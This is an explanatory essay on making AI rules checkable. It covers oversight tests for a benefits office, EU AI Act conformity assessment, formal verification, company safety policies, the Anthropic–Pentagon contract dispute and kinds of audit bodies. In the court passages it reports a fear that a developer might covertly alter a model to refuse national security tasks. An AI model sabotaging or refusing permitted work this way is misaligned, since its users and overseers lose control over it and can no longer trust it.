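The test cases would take about 100 hours a year, or 1% of the overseers' time. The limit of 4 wrongful rejections is also deliberate. Of the 2,000 refusals and cuts that the system recommends each month, 60 are wrong and 1,940 are right. Overseers who catch 70% of the errors correct 42 of them, and a false alarm rate of 2% means that they wrongly reject about 39 correct recommendations. A much higher limit would let them do more harm than good, if both kinds of mistake are equally serious. (With only 200 test cases, the 2% is a rough measure.)

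The rewritten rule has several drawbacks. "Appropriate oversight" covered every decision, but the new rule doesn't cover mistaken awards or unforeseen problems, such as a chatbot that discourages people from applying. Claimants may also want someone to listen to them, which a catch rate doesn't measure. An office that could reach 90% has little reason to exceed the minimum. Many politicians would also rather not sign a rule that openly allows 18 wrong refusals and cuts a month, although the vague version allowed errors too, without anyone having to say how many.

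A reasonable compromise is to keep the broad duty and add the precise one as a minimum. Failing the test would be a breach without further argument, but an office that passed could still be challenged over something the test did not cover. The office would lose some certainty but would still know in advance exactly what counts as failing the test, which was the more reasonable part of the Chamber's demand.

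### From a legal duty to a technical test

The EU's AI Act contains many duties as general as "appropriate oversight". *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) aims to show how an assessor could check them. It groups the Act's duties for high-risk systems under eleven headings, splits each heading into smaller requirements, and attaches verification methods to each requirement. It classes a method as a *control* if it checks that a safeguard or procedure exists, and as a *test* if it measures how the system behaves. It also records whether each method applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

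The Act, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which includes the system not being more confident than its results justify. The matching method is a test of *calibration*, which compares the system's stated confidence with how often it is right. If the benefits system marks 1,000 recommendations as 90% certain, about 900 of them should be correct. If only 780 are, the system is overconfident. With this mapping, the assessor knows what to measure, but somebody still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

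The mapping lists seven methods for human oversight, all of them controls. Assessors confirm, for example, that a person can take over the system at any time, that the organisation has defined its oversight arrangements, and that tamper-evident logs exist. But five of the seven methods for technical robustness are tests. The benefits office could satisfy every oversight control with six overseers who approve everything without reading it. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive, and a planted-error test would be an obvious addition.

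Some providers will struggle to obtain the evidence. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's main technical duties into questions for the builders of a hiring system based on another company's general-purpose model. The builder is responsible for the hiring system's compliance but may need technical information from the model's maker to answer the questions. A rule that can be checked in principle is of little use if the party it binds cannot get the evidence, so the duty to hand over information has to apply to the model's maker as well.

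### Who decides how much is enough

In EU product law, much of the missing detail comes from *harmonised standards*. The European Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a technical standard. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's official journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A joint committee of two such organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for the AI Act, and Buscemi and colleagues reported that the work was still under way in late 2025.

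Critics object that this lets private bodies make value judgements. Smuha points out that the Act borrows its approach from the regulation of products such as toys and measuring instruments. A committee of engineers is well placed to decide how to measure lead in a toy's paint. For a benefits system, the committee might have to decide how much more often the system may wrongly refuse disabled claimants than others. This is a question of fairness, and the people who write standards are not elected, often work for the companies concerned, and may have little training in fundamental rights. Smuha also complains more broadly that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks to providers, without adequate oversight or ways for people to seek redress.

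Defenders can reply that legislators could never write hundreds of pages of test methods or keep them up to date. The standards are also voluntary, so a provider may show compliance another way. The Commission decides whether to publish a standard's reference, and under Article 41 of the Act it can write its own specifications if the standards do too little for fundamental rights. The public has also gained some access to standards. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the EU's highest court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the toy safety standards at issue, because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

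These answers are only partly convincing. Following the standard will usually be the cheapest and safest course for a provider, so it is less voluntary than it seems, and the Commission can correct a hidden value judgement only if it notices it. It would be better for the standards body to choose the method and for someone accountable to voters to set the acceptable level. In the benefits office's rule, engineers could decide how to plant errors and calculate the margin, while the ministry would be accountable for the 70%.

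### What a machine can prove

For a few properties, a rule can require *formal verification*, which is stronger than testing. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, with another program checking each step of the proof. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, not just the inputs that were tested.

Until recently, formal verification took too much work to require of ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a proof of *memory safety*, which means that a program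 never reads or writes memory it should not touch. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from one library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Machine-checked proofs suit enforcement well because a reviewer has to trust only the program that checks the proof, not the AI that wrote it. The reviewer can then concentrate on whether the specification describes the right property. The benefits office could demand a proof that no refusal takes effect until someone on the list of authorised overseers has approved it. It could also demand one that the payment software follows the statutory formula for any income entered.

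A mathematical proof about the software cannot show that the overseer read the file, that the payslip is genuine or that the oversight is appropriate, because nobody can write those conditions as a specification of the software. It also cannot show that a trained model's recommendations are correct, because a full definition of a correct recommendation would have to settle every disputed claim in advance. A specification can also be wrong. Even if someone had proved that the Robodebt software averaged income exactly as its designers intended, the debts would still have been unlawful.

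### Rules that companies write for themselves

Many of the most specific safety rules for the most capable AI models have come from the companies that build the models. These rules can be precise and quick to adapt, but a company can usually rewrite the rules that bind it.

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. This was a fairly good rule by the standards of such documents, because it named the company, described the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, and specified what would happen if those safeguards were not ready. But Anthropic could change the policy, and in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

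In explaining version 3 of the policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also argued that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do, and adds published safety goals and regular risk reports.

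These are serious arguments. A promise that a company cannot keep is worth little, and announcing the change was better than quietly ignoring the old text. But a commitment to pause has to withstand competition. If the company may withdraw it because competitors have not stopped, outsiders cannot rely on it when it matters most. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

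A rule that a developer writes for itself is harder to abandon if someone else has a say in changing it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, is a modest step in this direction. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish their reasons within 30 days of any material change. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its own rule, but it can still weaken the rule if it explains why. A contract goes further if both parties must agree to any change, which is one reason the terms of military contracts have become so important.

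## Contract limits on military and surveillance use

An AI company can use a contract to limit what an army or intelligence service does with its model. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each negotiated such limits with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The parties disagreed about how to word the limits and who should have the power to enforce them, and it was doubtful whether a supplier could check that they were followed at all.

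### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while those limits were in force. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

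In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

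On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The first threat treats a company as a danger to national security, while the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

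Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two prohibitions. It could not see the department's prompts. Monitoring software in the government version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything. Once the department had a model, the company could not alter it or shut it down. If an officer had used Claude for something the contract prohibited, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a contractor, a journalist or the department itself.

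This lack of access helped Anthropic in court. In its main memorandum, the department had warned that the company might disable or change the model in the middle of an operation, but the court found that the company could not do so. The lack of access also made Anthropic's limits almost impossible to check.

### Two courts, opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also held that the designation did not fit its statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Her ruling did not require the department to accept Anthropic's terms or prevent it from choosing another supplier. The government planned to appeal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US judge strikes down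 Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, rejected Anthropic's challenge under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also said the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

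The majority's fear is easier to understand for future models than for those already in use, because a company could train its next model to refuse certain tasks. Judge Lin partly answered this by noting that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and that the government had not explained in the record why those tests would miss such a change.

The department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work for now, despite the ruling in California. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department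 of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement, which allows all lawful purposes, on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The parts OpenAI published bar the department from using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the model in the cloud with its own safety software. Amodei called this software "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was writing about a competitor hours after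 losing the government's business.

Google signed about two months later. Its contract reportedly says the company's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government operations.

The benefits office shows how much the wording matters. Suppose its software supplier wants an overseer to decide every refusal. The supplier could write this limit in three ways:

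- The office *will not* use the system to refuse a claim unless an overseer has decided the case. One refusal without an overseer is a breach.
- The office will not use the system to refuse a claim by itself *where the law or the office's own policy requires a human decision*. If the law is silent and the office changes its policy, it can refuse all 2,000 claims automatically without a breach.
- The system *should not* be used to refuse claims without appropriate oversight, and the supplier may not veto lawful decisions. The supplier has stated a preference, but it may have no remedy if the office ignores it.

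Anthropic's prohibitions resemble the first version, OpenAI's limit on weapons the second, and Google's clause the third. Even the first version's effectiveness depends on how well the supplier can detect breaches.

The department policy behind OpenAI's limit on weapons is mainly Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

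The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, and let the weapon select individual targets. A contract that prohibits only what the directive prohibits would therefore allow much of what Anthropic refused. The directive is also the department's own policy, which it can rewrite without asking Congress. OpenAI has said its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. That would prevent a later relaxation of the rules from weakening the contract, but would not add any restrictions to the 2023 text.

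### Who should decide what is lawful enough

The department's objection was mainly about authority. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. But Hegseth refused to let any supplier "hold any veto power" over the department. Voters can replace a president but not the head of a software company, and soldiers need to know that their tools will work when they need them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

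This argument is strong against a company that wants to approve individual operations. Emil Michael, a senior official, said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Commanders could not plan operations that depended on the outcome of such a call. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The argument is weaker against a fixed limit that the customer knows before signing, because the customer can plan around it or buy elsewhere. Hegseth himself said the department had many other suppliers.

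Anthropic's defenders reply that limiting use to what is "lawful" gives little protection where the law is weak. A law that restricts wiretaps may do little to stop an agency from buying location records for millions of phones and using a model to work out who attends which church. People also can't challenge this profiling in court if they never learn of it, so in practice "lawful" may mean whatever the department's lawyers have approved. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out to his colleagues that a series of strikes off the coast of Venezuela had killed more than 150 people and that the department had called the strikes lawful.

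Both sides have a point, but the democratic argument is a stronger case for Congress setting limits than for requiring companies to sell without conditions. Until Congress acts, contracts are one of the few ways to set limits stricter than the law.

### Turner's definition of human control

Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for limits that Google could have offered in place of "all lawful use", and sent it to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, and Google signed its agreement without adopting the proposal. Turner left the company and published the proposal in 2026. He wanted it to rule out the most questionable uses while allowing widely accepted ones such as missile defence. He expected Google's cloud division to push deals through any loophole he left.

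His first standard prohibits using the company's AI in a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each engagement. An identifiable person must answer for the decision under the relevant law and form an independent judgement about the target, the danger to people who are not fighting, and the law of armed conflict. A commander must also take responsibility for the system as a whole. The standard covers both lethal and non-lethal force. It exempts systems that defend against incoming missiles or drones, because these often have to respond faster than a person can.

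A system fails the standard if its recommendations are too rapid, numerous or complex for people to evaluate, even if a person formally approves each one. The reviewers consider the number of recommendations per person, the time for each decision relative to its difficulty, the quality of the information, the screen design and the pace of operations. Turner's limit therefore explicitly distinguishes real from nominal oversight, which Directive 3000.09 does not clearly do.

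He set no fixed thresholds, because he did not want the company to dictate military procedures. This makes sense because the time needed to review a target depends on the target. In a hypothetical twelve-hour shift, four officers have 2,880 minutes between them. If the system recommends 96 targets, they have 30 minutes for each, and if it recommends 720, they have four. Four minutes may be plenty to confirm that a radar station has not moved, but far too little to decide whether a man in a crowded building is a fighter.

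The drawback is that two reviewers could disagree about those four minutes and nobody could prove either wrong. The framework reduces this problem by requiring reviewers to write down their criteria and cite them in every finding. Planting false targets in an exercise would do more, because reviewers could then measure the share that were caught instead of arguing about minutes.

### The ban on untargeted profiling

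Turner's second standard prohibits using the company's AI to turn bulk data into profiles, risk scores or predictions about people investigators have not already identified from specific facts. It applies however the agency obtained the data, including by buying it. An agency could not give the model a million people's phone records and ask who looks dangerous, but it could ask about a named suspect. To ask about anyone in the United States, or about a citizen or permanent resident anywhere, the agency would also need a judge's order for that individual.

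Before an agency subjects someone to sustained analysis, a human reviewer must find grounds for suspicion that are independent of the model output that first drew attention to that person. When threats are rare, most of the people a model flags can be harmless. Suppose 100 of the million people are dangerous, and the model flags 90 of them along with 1% of everyone else. It would flag 10,089 people, of whom fewer than 1% would be dangerous.

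This standard is much easier to check than the first, because an auditor with access to the system can see whether an analyst started with a name or with a whole database. It also restricts the customer more, because part of an intelligence agency's job is to find people it does not yet know about. The framework allows this in areas of active armed conflict, but in peacetime it would prevent an agency from searching bulk data for an unknown attacker. An agency could reasonably argue that the ban goes too far, particularly if human analysts may lawfully search the same data without AI.

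### Tying permission to what the company can see

The framework's best idea is to make the permitted uses depend on where the model runs, because a company cannot check a model it has no access to.

| Where the model runs | What the company can do | What the customer may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud | Monitor, update and suspend | Any use that meets the two standards |
| The customer's premises, with a live connection to the company | The same, through the connection | Any use that meets the two standards |
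| A disconnected network | Nothing while the model runs | Only work such as translation or maintenance planning, with a specialised model and a licence that expires after 12 months |

Under these rules, Anthropic's arrangement would not have qualified for targeting or the analysis of individuals, because the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor suspend it.

On a disconnected network, the customer may hold the model's weights and could try to retrain it for prohibited work. Turner proposes providing a model built for one task, after engineers have removed its other abilities as far as they can. He accepts that a determined customer might recover them, but wants this to take more effort than it is worth. That aim is sensible but hard to verify, especially against a customer with the resources of a defence department.

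For connected systems, the company must be able to suspend a customer within 72 hours of having a reasonable basis to believe the customer has broken the rules. The Chief Scientist and the chief executive decide whether to suspend, and they can restrict part of the service instead if a full suspension would endanger people. If a customer blocks monitoring or audits, the company must suspend the service within 15 days unless the customer restores enough access.

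Seventy-two hours is little time for a company to investigate a government, but much can happen in a war in that time. At the faster rate, the four officers in the example above would receive another 2,160 recommendations in those three days. Suspension could therefore stop a continuing pattern of misuse but would come too late to prevent an individual attack.

A larger problem is that the department said it feared a supplier's ability to suspend service. Anthropic could tell Judge Lin that it had no way to shut Claude down, but a company that followed Turner's framework would have deliberately built one. The D.C. Circuit has already accepted a weaker ground for excluding a supplier. A checkable limit can therefore make a supplier look more dangerous to the customer.

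Turner proposes a partial solution in his rules on targeting and on contracts that allow all lawful uses. The government would show its legal analysis to the company's lawyers and a few staff with security clearance, and a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would verify compliance. The auditor could examine how the system is used but could not switch it off. The department would still have to agree to give an outsider access, and Turner says the company should decline any contract in which classification rules would prevent its checks.

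### A review body that cannot block a contract

Turner assigns contract review to a seven-member body inside the company. At least four members come from AI research, two from teams that work with government customers, and one from outside AI research and engineering, such as an expert in the law of war. The body has ten business days to review any contract that might involve targeting or profiling before the company signs it, and can extend that by ten more.

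If the body finds that a contract breaks a standard, the contract is on hold until the Chief Scientist or the chief executive has started to correct the problem or has explained in writing why the company will go ahead. The body cannot stop them from going ahead. Its only veto is over changes that would weaken the monitoring and suspension systems. Turner reasoned that executives were more likely to accept a body that left the decision to them, and that the main danger was that Google would quietly hollow out the body, as he believed it had done with its 2018 AI principles. Anyone who wants to dissolve the body or cut its budget must therefore give staff 30 days' notice, and a notice to dissolve it must disclose any unresolved findings.

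The Chief Scientist appoints the members and is the only person who can remove them during their terms. This keeps the body within the existing management structure, which makes it easier to adopt. Turner offset the risk by reserving most seats for researchers with no career stake in defence sales. If the Chief Scientist leaves, the body's chair takes over the power to appoint and remove members. That rule would soon have mattered at Google, where Jeff Dean, who had pledged in 2018 not to support autonomous weapons, left the post in August 2026. But the rule does not protect against a Chief Scientist who stays and wants a compliant body. The first members' terms last one, two or three years, so the Chief Scientist could replace all seven within three years as their terms expire.

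A company lawyer sits in on the body's deliberations so that its findings are *legally privileged*, meaning that an opponent in a lawsuit cannot demand to see them. Turner gives liability as the reason. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against a defence contractor, CACI, over abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison. He argues that a company with a record of careful review could defend itself better and could choose to show that record to a court. Executives would also accept frank criticism more easily if outsiders could not obtain it.

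Legal privilege is the weakest part of the design. If leaders overrode a warning and people died as a result, the finding would be among the most important evidence the victims could have, and the framework would help keep it from them. The privilege also may not hold. It covers communications made to obtain legal advice, so a lawyer's presence does not automatically protect an engineer's judgement about a targeting system. Courts are also reluctant to let a company show them the helpful part of a privileged record and withhold the rest.

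The body's main sanction is an annual report to the company's AI staff, which gives the number of findings that leaders overrode but doesn't describe them. Staff can't tell from the count whether three overridden findings concerned minor database contracts or weapons programmes, or whether a zero means that every contract was sound or that the members had stopped objecting. The framework partly makes up for this by letting employees ask about the status of any project they work on. If leaders have overridden a finding against the project, the company cannot require those employees to stay on it.

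Turner's experience suggests that informing staff may not be enough. About 250 researchers signed his petition to Dean within a day or two, and Google still made the agreement. Before that campaign, he had concluded that Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned but might listen to a few hard-to-replace people. By that reasoning, the override count works only if it prompts those few people to act.

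The framework also lets the body take a disputed finding to the company's board, but this requires five of the seven votes for a finding about targeting and six for one about profiling. The two members from government sales could therefore keep any profiling case from the board by both voting against it. If they instead recused themselves because the contract was their own team's, only five votes would remain, and on a literal reading the case still could not go forward. Turner included this route partly as something to concede in negotiations, so he may not have expected it to survive.

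A company could strengthen the sanction by sending the override count and the findings behind it to the congressional committees that oversee the department. The company would have to waive some of the legal privilege, but those committees already handle classified material, and their members answer to voters. The department would then have little basis to complain that unelected executives were deciding how the military may fight.

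## Choosing which kind of body reviews the system

Turner's review body would have been part of the company, whose executives would have made the final decision. The rewritten rule for the benefits office requires a reviewer that the office does not choose, but does not specify the kind of body. Governments and companies have tried or proposed at least seven kinds.

| Kind of body | Who appoints it | What it can demand | Can it stop a system? | What it publishes | Where people have tried it |
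|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review team | The organisation's managers | Whatever managers allow | Only if managers give it that power | Usually nothing | Large US banks, US federal agencies |
| Hired auditor | The company under review | Whatever the contract allows | No | Whatever the client or the law requires | New York's hiring audits |
| Certifier under EU product law | A government approves it, the provider picks it | Documents and data, and the model itself if necessary | Yes, by refusing a certificate | The certificate, but not the full assessment | Medical devices |
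| Government institute | The government | Whatever companies agree to share | No | Selected results | UK and US |
| Licensed private verifier | A government licenses it, the developer picks it | Unredacted records, staff and systems | No, but it can refer an urgent danger to the government | A summary and a redacted report, through the developer | Nowhere yet for advanced AI |
| Industry body under government supervision | Undecided | Models, up to 30 days before release | Not at first | Undecided | US stockbroking |
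| Standing board funded through a trust | The company at first, then the board itself | Information it reasonably needs for a case | Only in individual cases | Its decisions, and how the company responded | Meta's social networks |

### Reviewers inside the organisation

Banks use statistical models to estimate things like the chance that a borrower will default. US regulators have published guidance on checking these models since at least 2011. The latest version is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other regulators. It recommends *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by experts who have the right skills, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. An analyst who finds a flaw in a lending model does not provide effective challenge if the head of lending can ignore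 the finding.

Internal reviewers know the system better than outside reviewers can. They can object to a design before anyone has built it, and they are still there when the system changes. Under the guidance, banks generally validate a model before first using it and then keep comparing its estimates with what happens.

But internal reviewers work for the same employer as the people whose work they check. Robodebt's in-house lawyers gave largely correct advice in 2014, and the scheme went ahead anyway. Under the guidance, the rigour of a review matters more than the reviewers' place in the organisation, and internal auditors check whether the whole process works. This reasonably addresses doubts about the quality of the analysis, but it helps little when managers disregard good analysis.

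The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker (2026) complained that this leaves banks to sort out many of the problems of AI agents on their own. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about such systems. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and most rule-based software, so Robodebt's averaging formula would probably have fallen outside it.

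The Executive Office of the President's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires each US federal agency to set up an independent review of "high-impact" AI uses before an official accepts the risk. If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk, it must stop using the system. The memo does not cover national security systems.

The weak point is the agency's Chief AI Officer, who sets up the review process but is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The officer can also waive the required safeguards, although the agency must publish each waiver and report it to the White House budget office, according to a law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Publication at least lets outsiders see when an agency has exempted itself.

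### Auditors that the company hires

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use.
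2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord had no dates until the companies met officials on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January as well, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

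Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that hired an auditor on 31 December and never received a report would have kept its promise to hire one. The accord also creates no new legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

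The main advantage of hired auditors is speed. The accord gave six competitors a common structure for outside review without waiting for Congress. A company may also show a contractor secrets that it would not show a stranger. But the company picks the auditor and writes the terms, which can lead to poor audits. Some of the audits that employers published under New York's hiring law relied on randomly generated scores.

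The accord's defenders can point to the fourth layer, because an auditor who reports to independent directors is harder for managers to silence. The signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, though, the company still decides what the auditor sees and whether the public hears about it. (The next section deals with how companies choose and pay auditors.)

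AI developers generally see outside review as an addition to their own safety work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. Internal teams know their systems in depth, few outside organisations can assess them well, and assessors lack common technical standards.

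The report distinguishes three jobs for outside assessors. In *confirmation*, they check the developer's own tests, for instance by repeating one in which a model fell just short of a dangerous ability. In *robustness* work, they use their own methods, such as trying to break through the safeguards. In *supplementation*, they provide skills or staff that the developer lacks.

The Frontier Model Forum is right that outsiders cannot replace internal teams, because someone who visits twice a year will not catch a fault that an engineer introduced last week. But that does not justify letting developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, as the Forum's report does. One weakness of confirmation is that it starts from the developer's own framework. The Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt was close to this kind of review, and it failed partly because it accepted the departments'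 account of the law.

### Certification under EU product law

*Conformity assessment* is the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets EU legal requirements before selling it. One might assume that an outside inspector approves every high-risk AI system, but for most of the uses on the AI Act's high-risk list the provider assesses itself. Article 43 of the Act sets out who does the work:

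| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and public benefits | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Usually the notified body that assesses the product |

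A *notified body* is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to carry out these assessments. For biometric systems that police or migration authorities will use, a public regulator does the assessment instead. The provider chooses the notified body and pays it. The body can demand documents and data, and can inspect the trained model if it has no other way to check compliance. If it refuses a certificate, the provider cannot legally sell the system. No other outside reviewer in the first table can currently keep a product off the market.

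The benefits office's system would be high-risk in the EU, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for benefits. Yet the software company would carry out the assessment and sign the declaration itself. The Act's drafters justified this on the grounds that professional certifiers had experience with product safety but not with the risks of systems like this one. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to more uses. Until then, enforcement depends on regulators catching a false or careless declaration after the product is on sale.

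Outside certification can stop a bad product before anyone uses it, but certifiers may rely heavily on paperwork. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that such bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine the devices. Legislators can correct this weakness, and EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of medical devices, but that change came only after a scandal.

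### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models. They do not depend on developers for business, and they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that few private auditors are allowed to see. The Frontier Model Forum also says outside testing may be especially helpful on classified subjects.

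In late 2024 the British institute and CAISI's predecessor published joint reports on models that Anthropic and OpenAI had let them test before release. These reports show that testing before release can work when a company is willing. But neither institute has a general right to see an unreleased model or to block its release.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom held senior AI posts in US government agencies, write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that companies currently grant access to their models at their own discretion, one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement. Models with downloadable weights are an exception because anyone can test them. In 2025, for example, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

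Governments without formal powers tend to improvise. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about hacking led US officials to improvise twice in summer 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Companies can't plan for such interventions, and the public can't easily judge them.

A law could give the institutes a right of access, but it would not remove the government's other interests. The US government also buys AI for its armed forces, and a federal judge found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism. A developer in Anthropic's position has reason to worry about who else in government will learn what its unreleased model can do. CAISI is also easy to redirect because the Commerce Secretary created it within his own department, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*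 notes. The bill would give CAISI a basis in law, which would make it harder to abolish, but it would still answer to politicians.

### Private verifiers with a government licence

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the idea, the government would set the objectives and licensed private regulators would compete over how best to achieve them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply a version of this to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Members of both parties introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

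Each of these developers would have to hire an *independent verification organisation* that holds a licence from the Commerce Department. The review would then run as follows:

1. The verifier examines unredacted records, systems and staff. Its report must describe any material limit on its access.
2. At least every six months, it sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time.
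3. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it will do about the recommendations. The verifier has seven days to say whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response, including the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report to both at once is an excellent rule. In Robodebt, officials used the Ombudsman's request for comments to rewrite his findings before anyone else saw them. The bill also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

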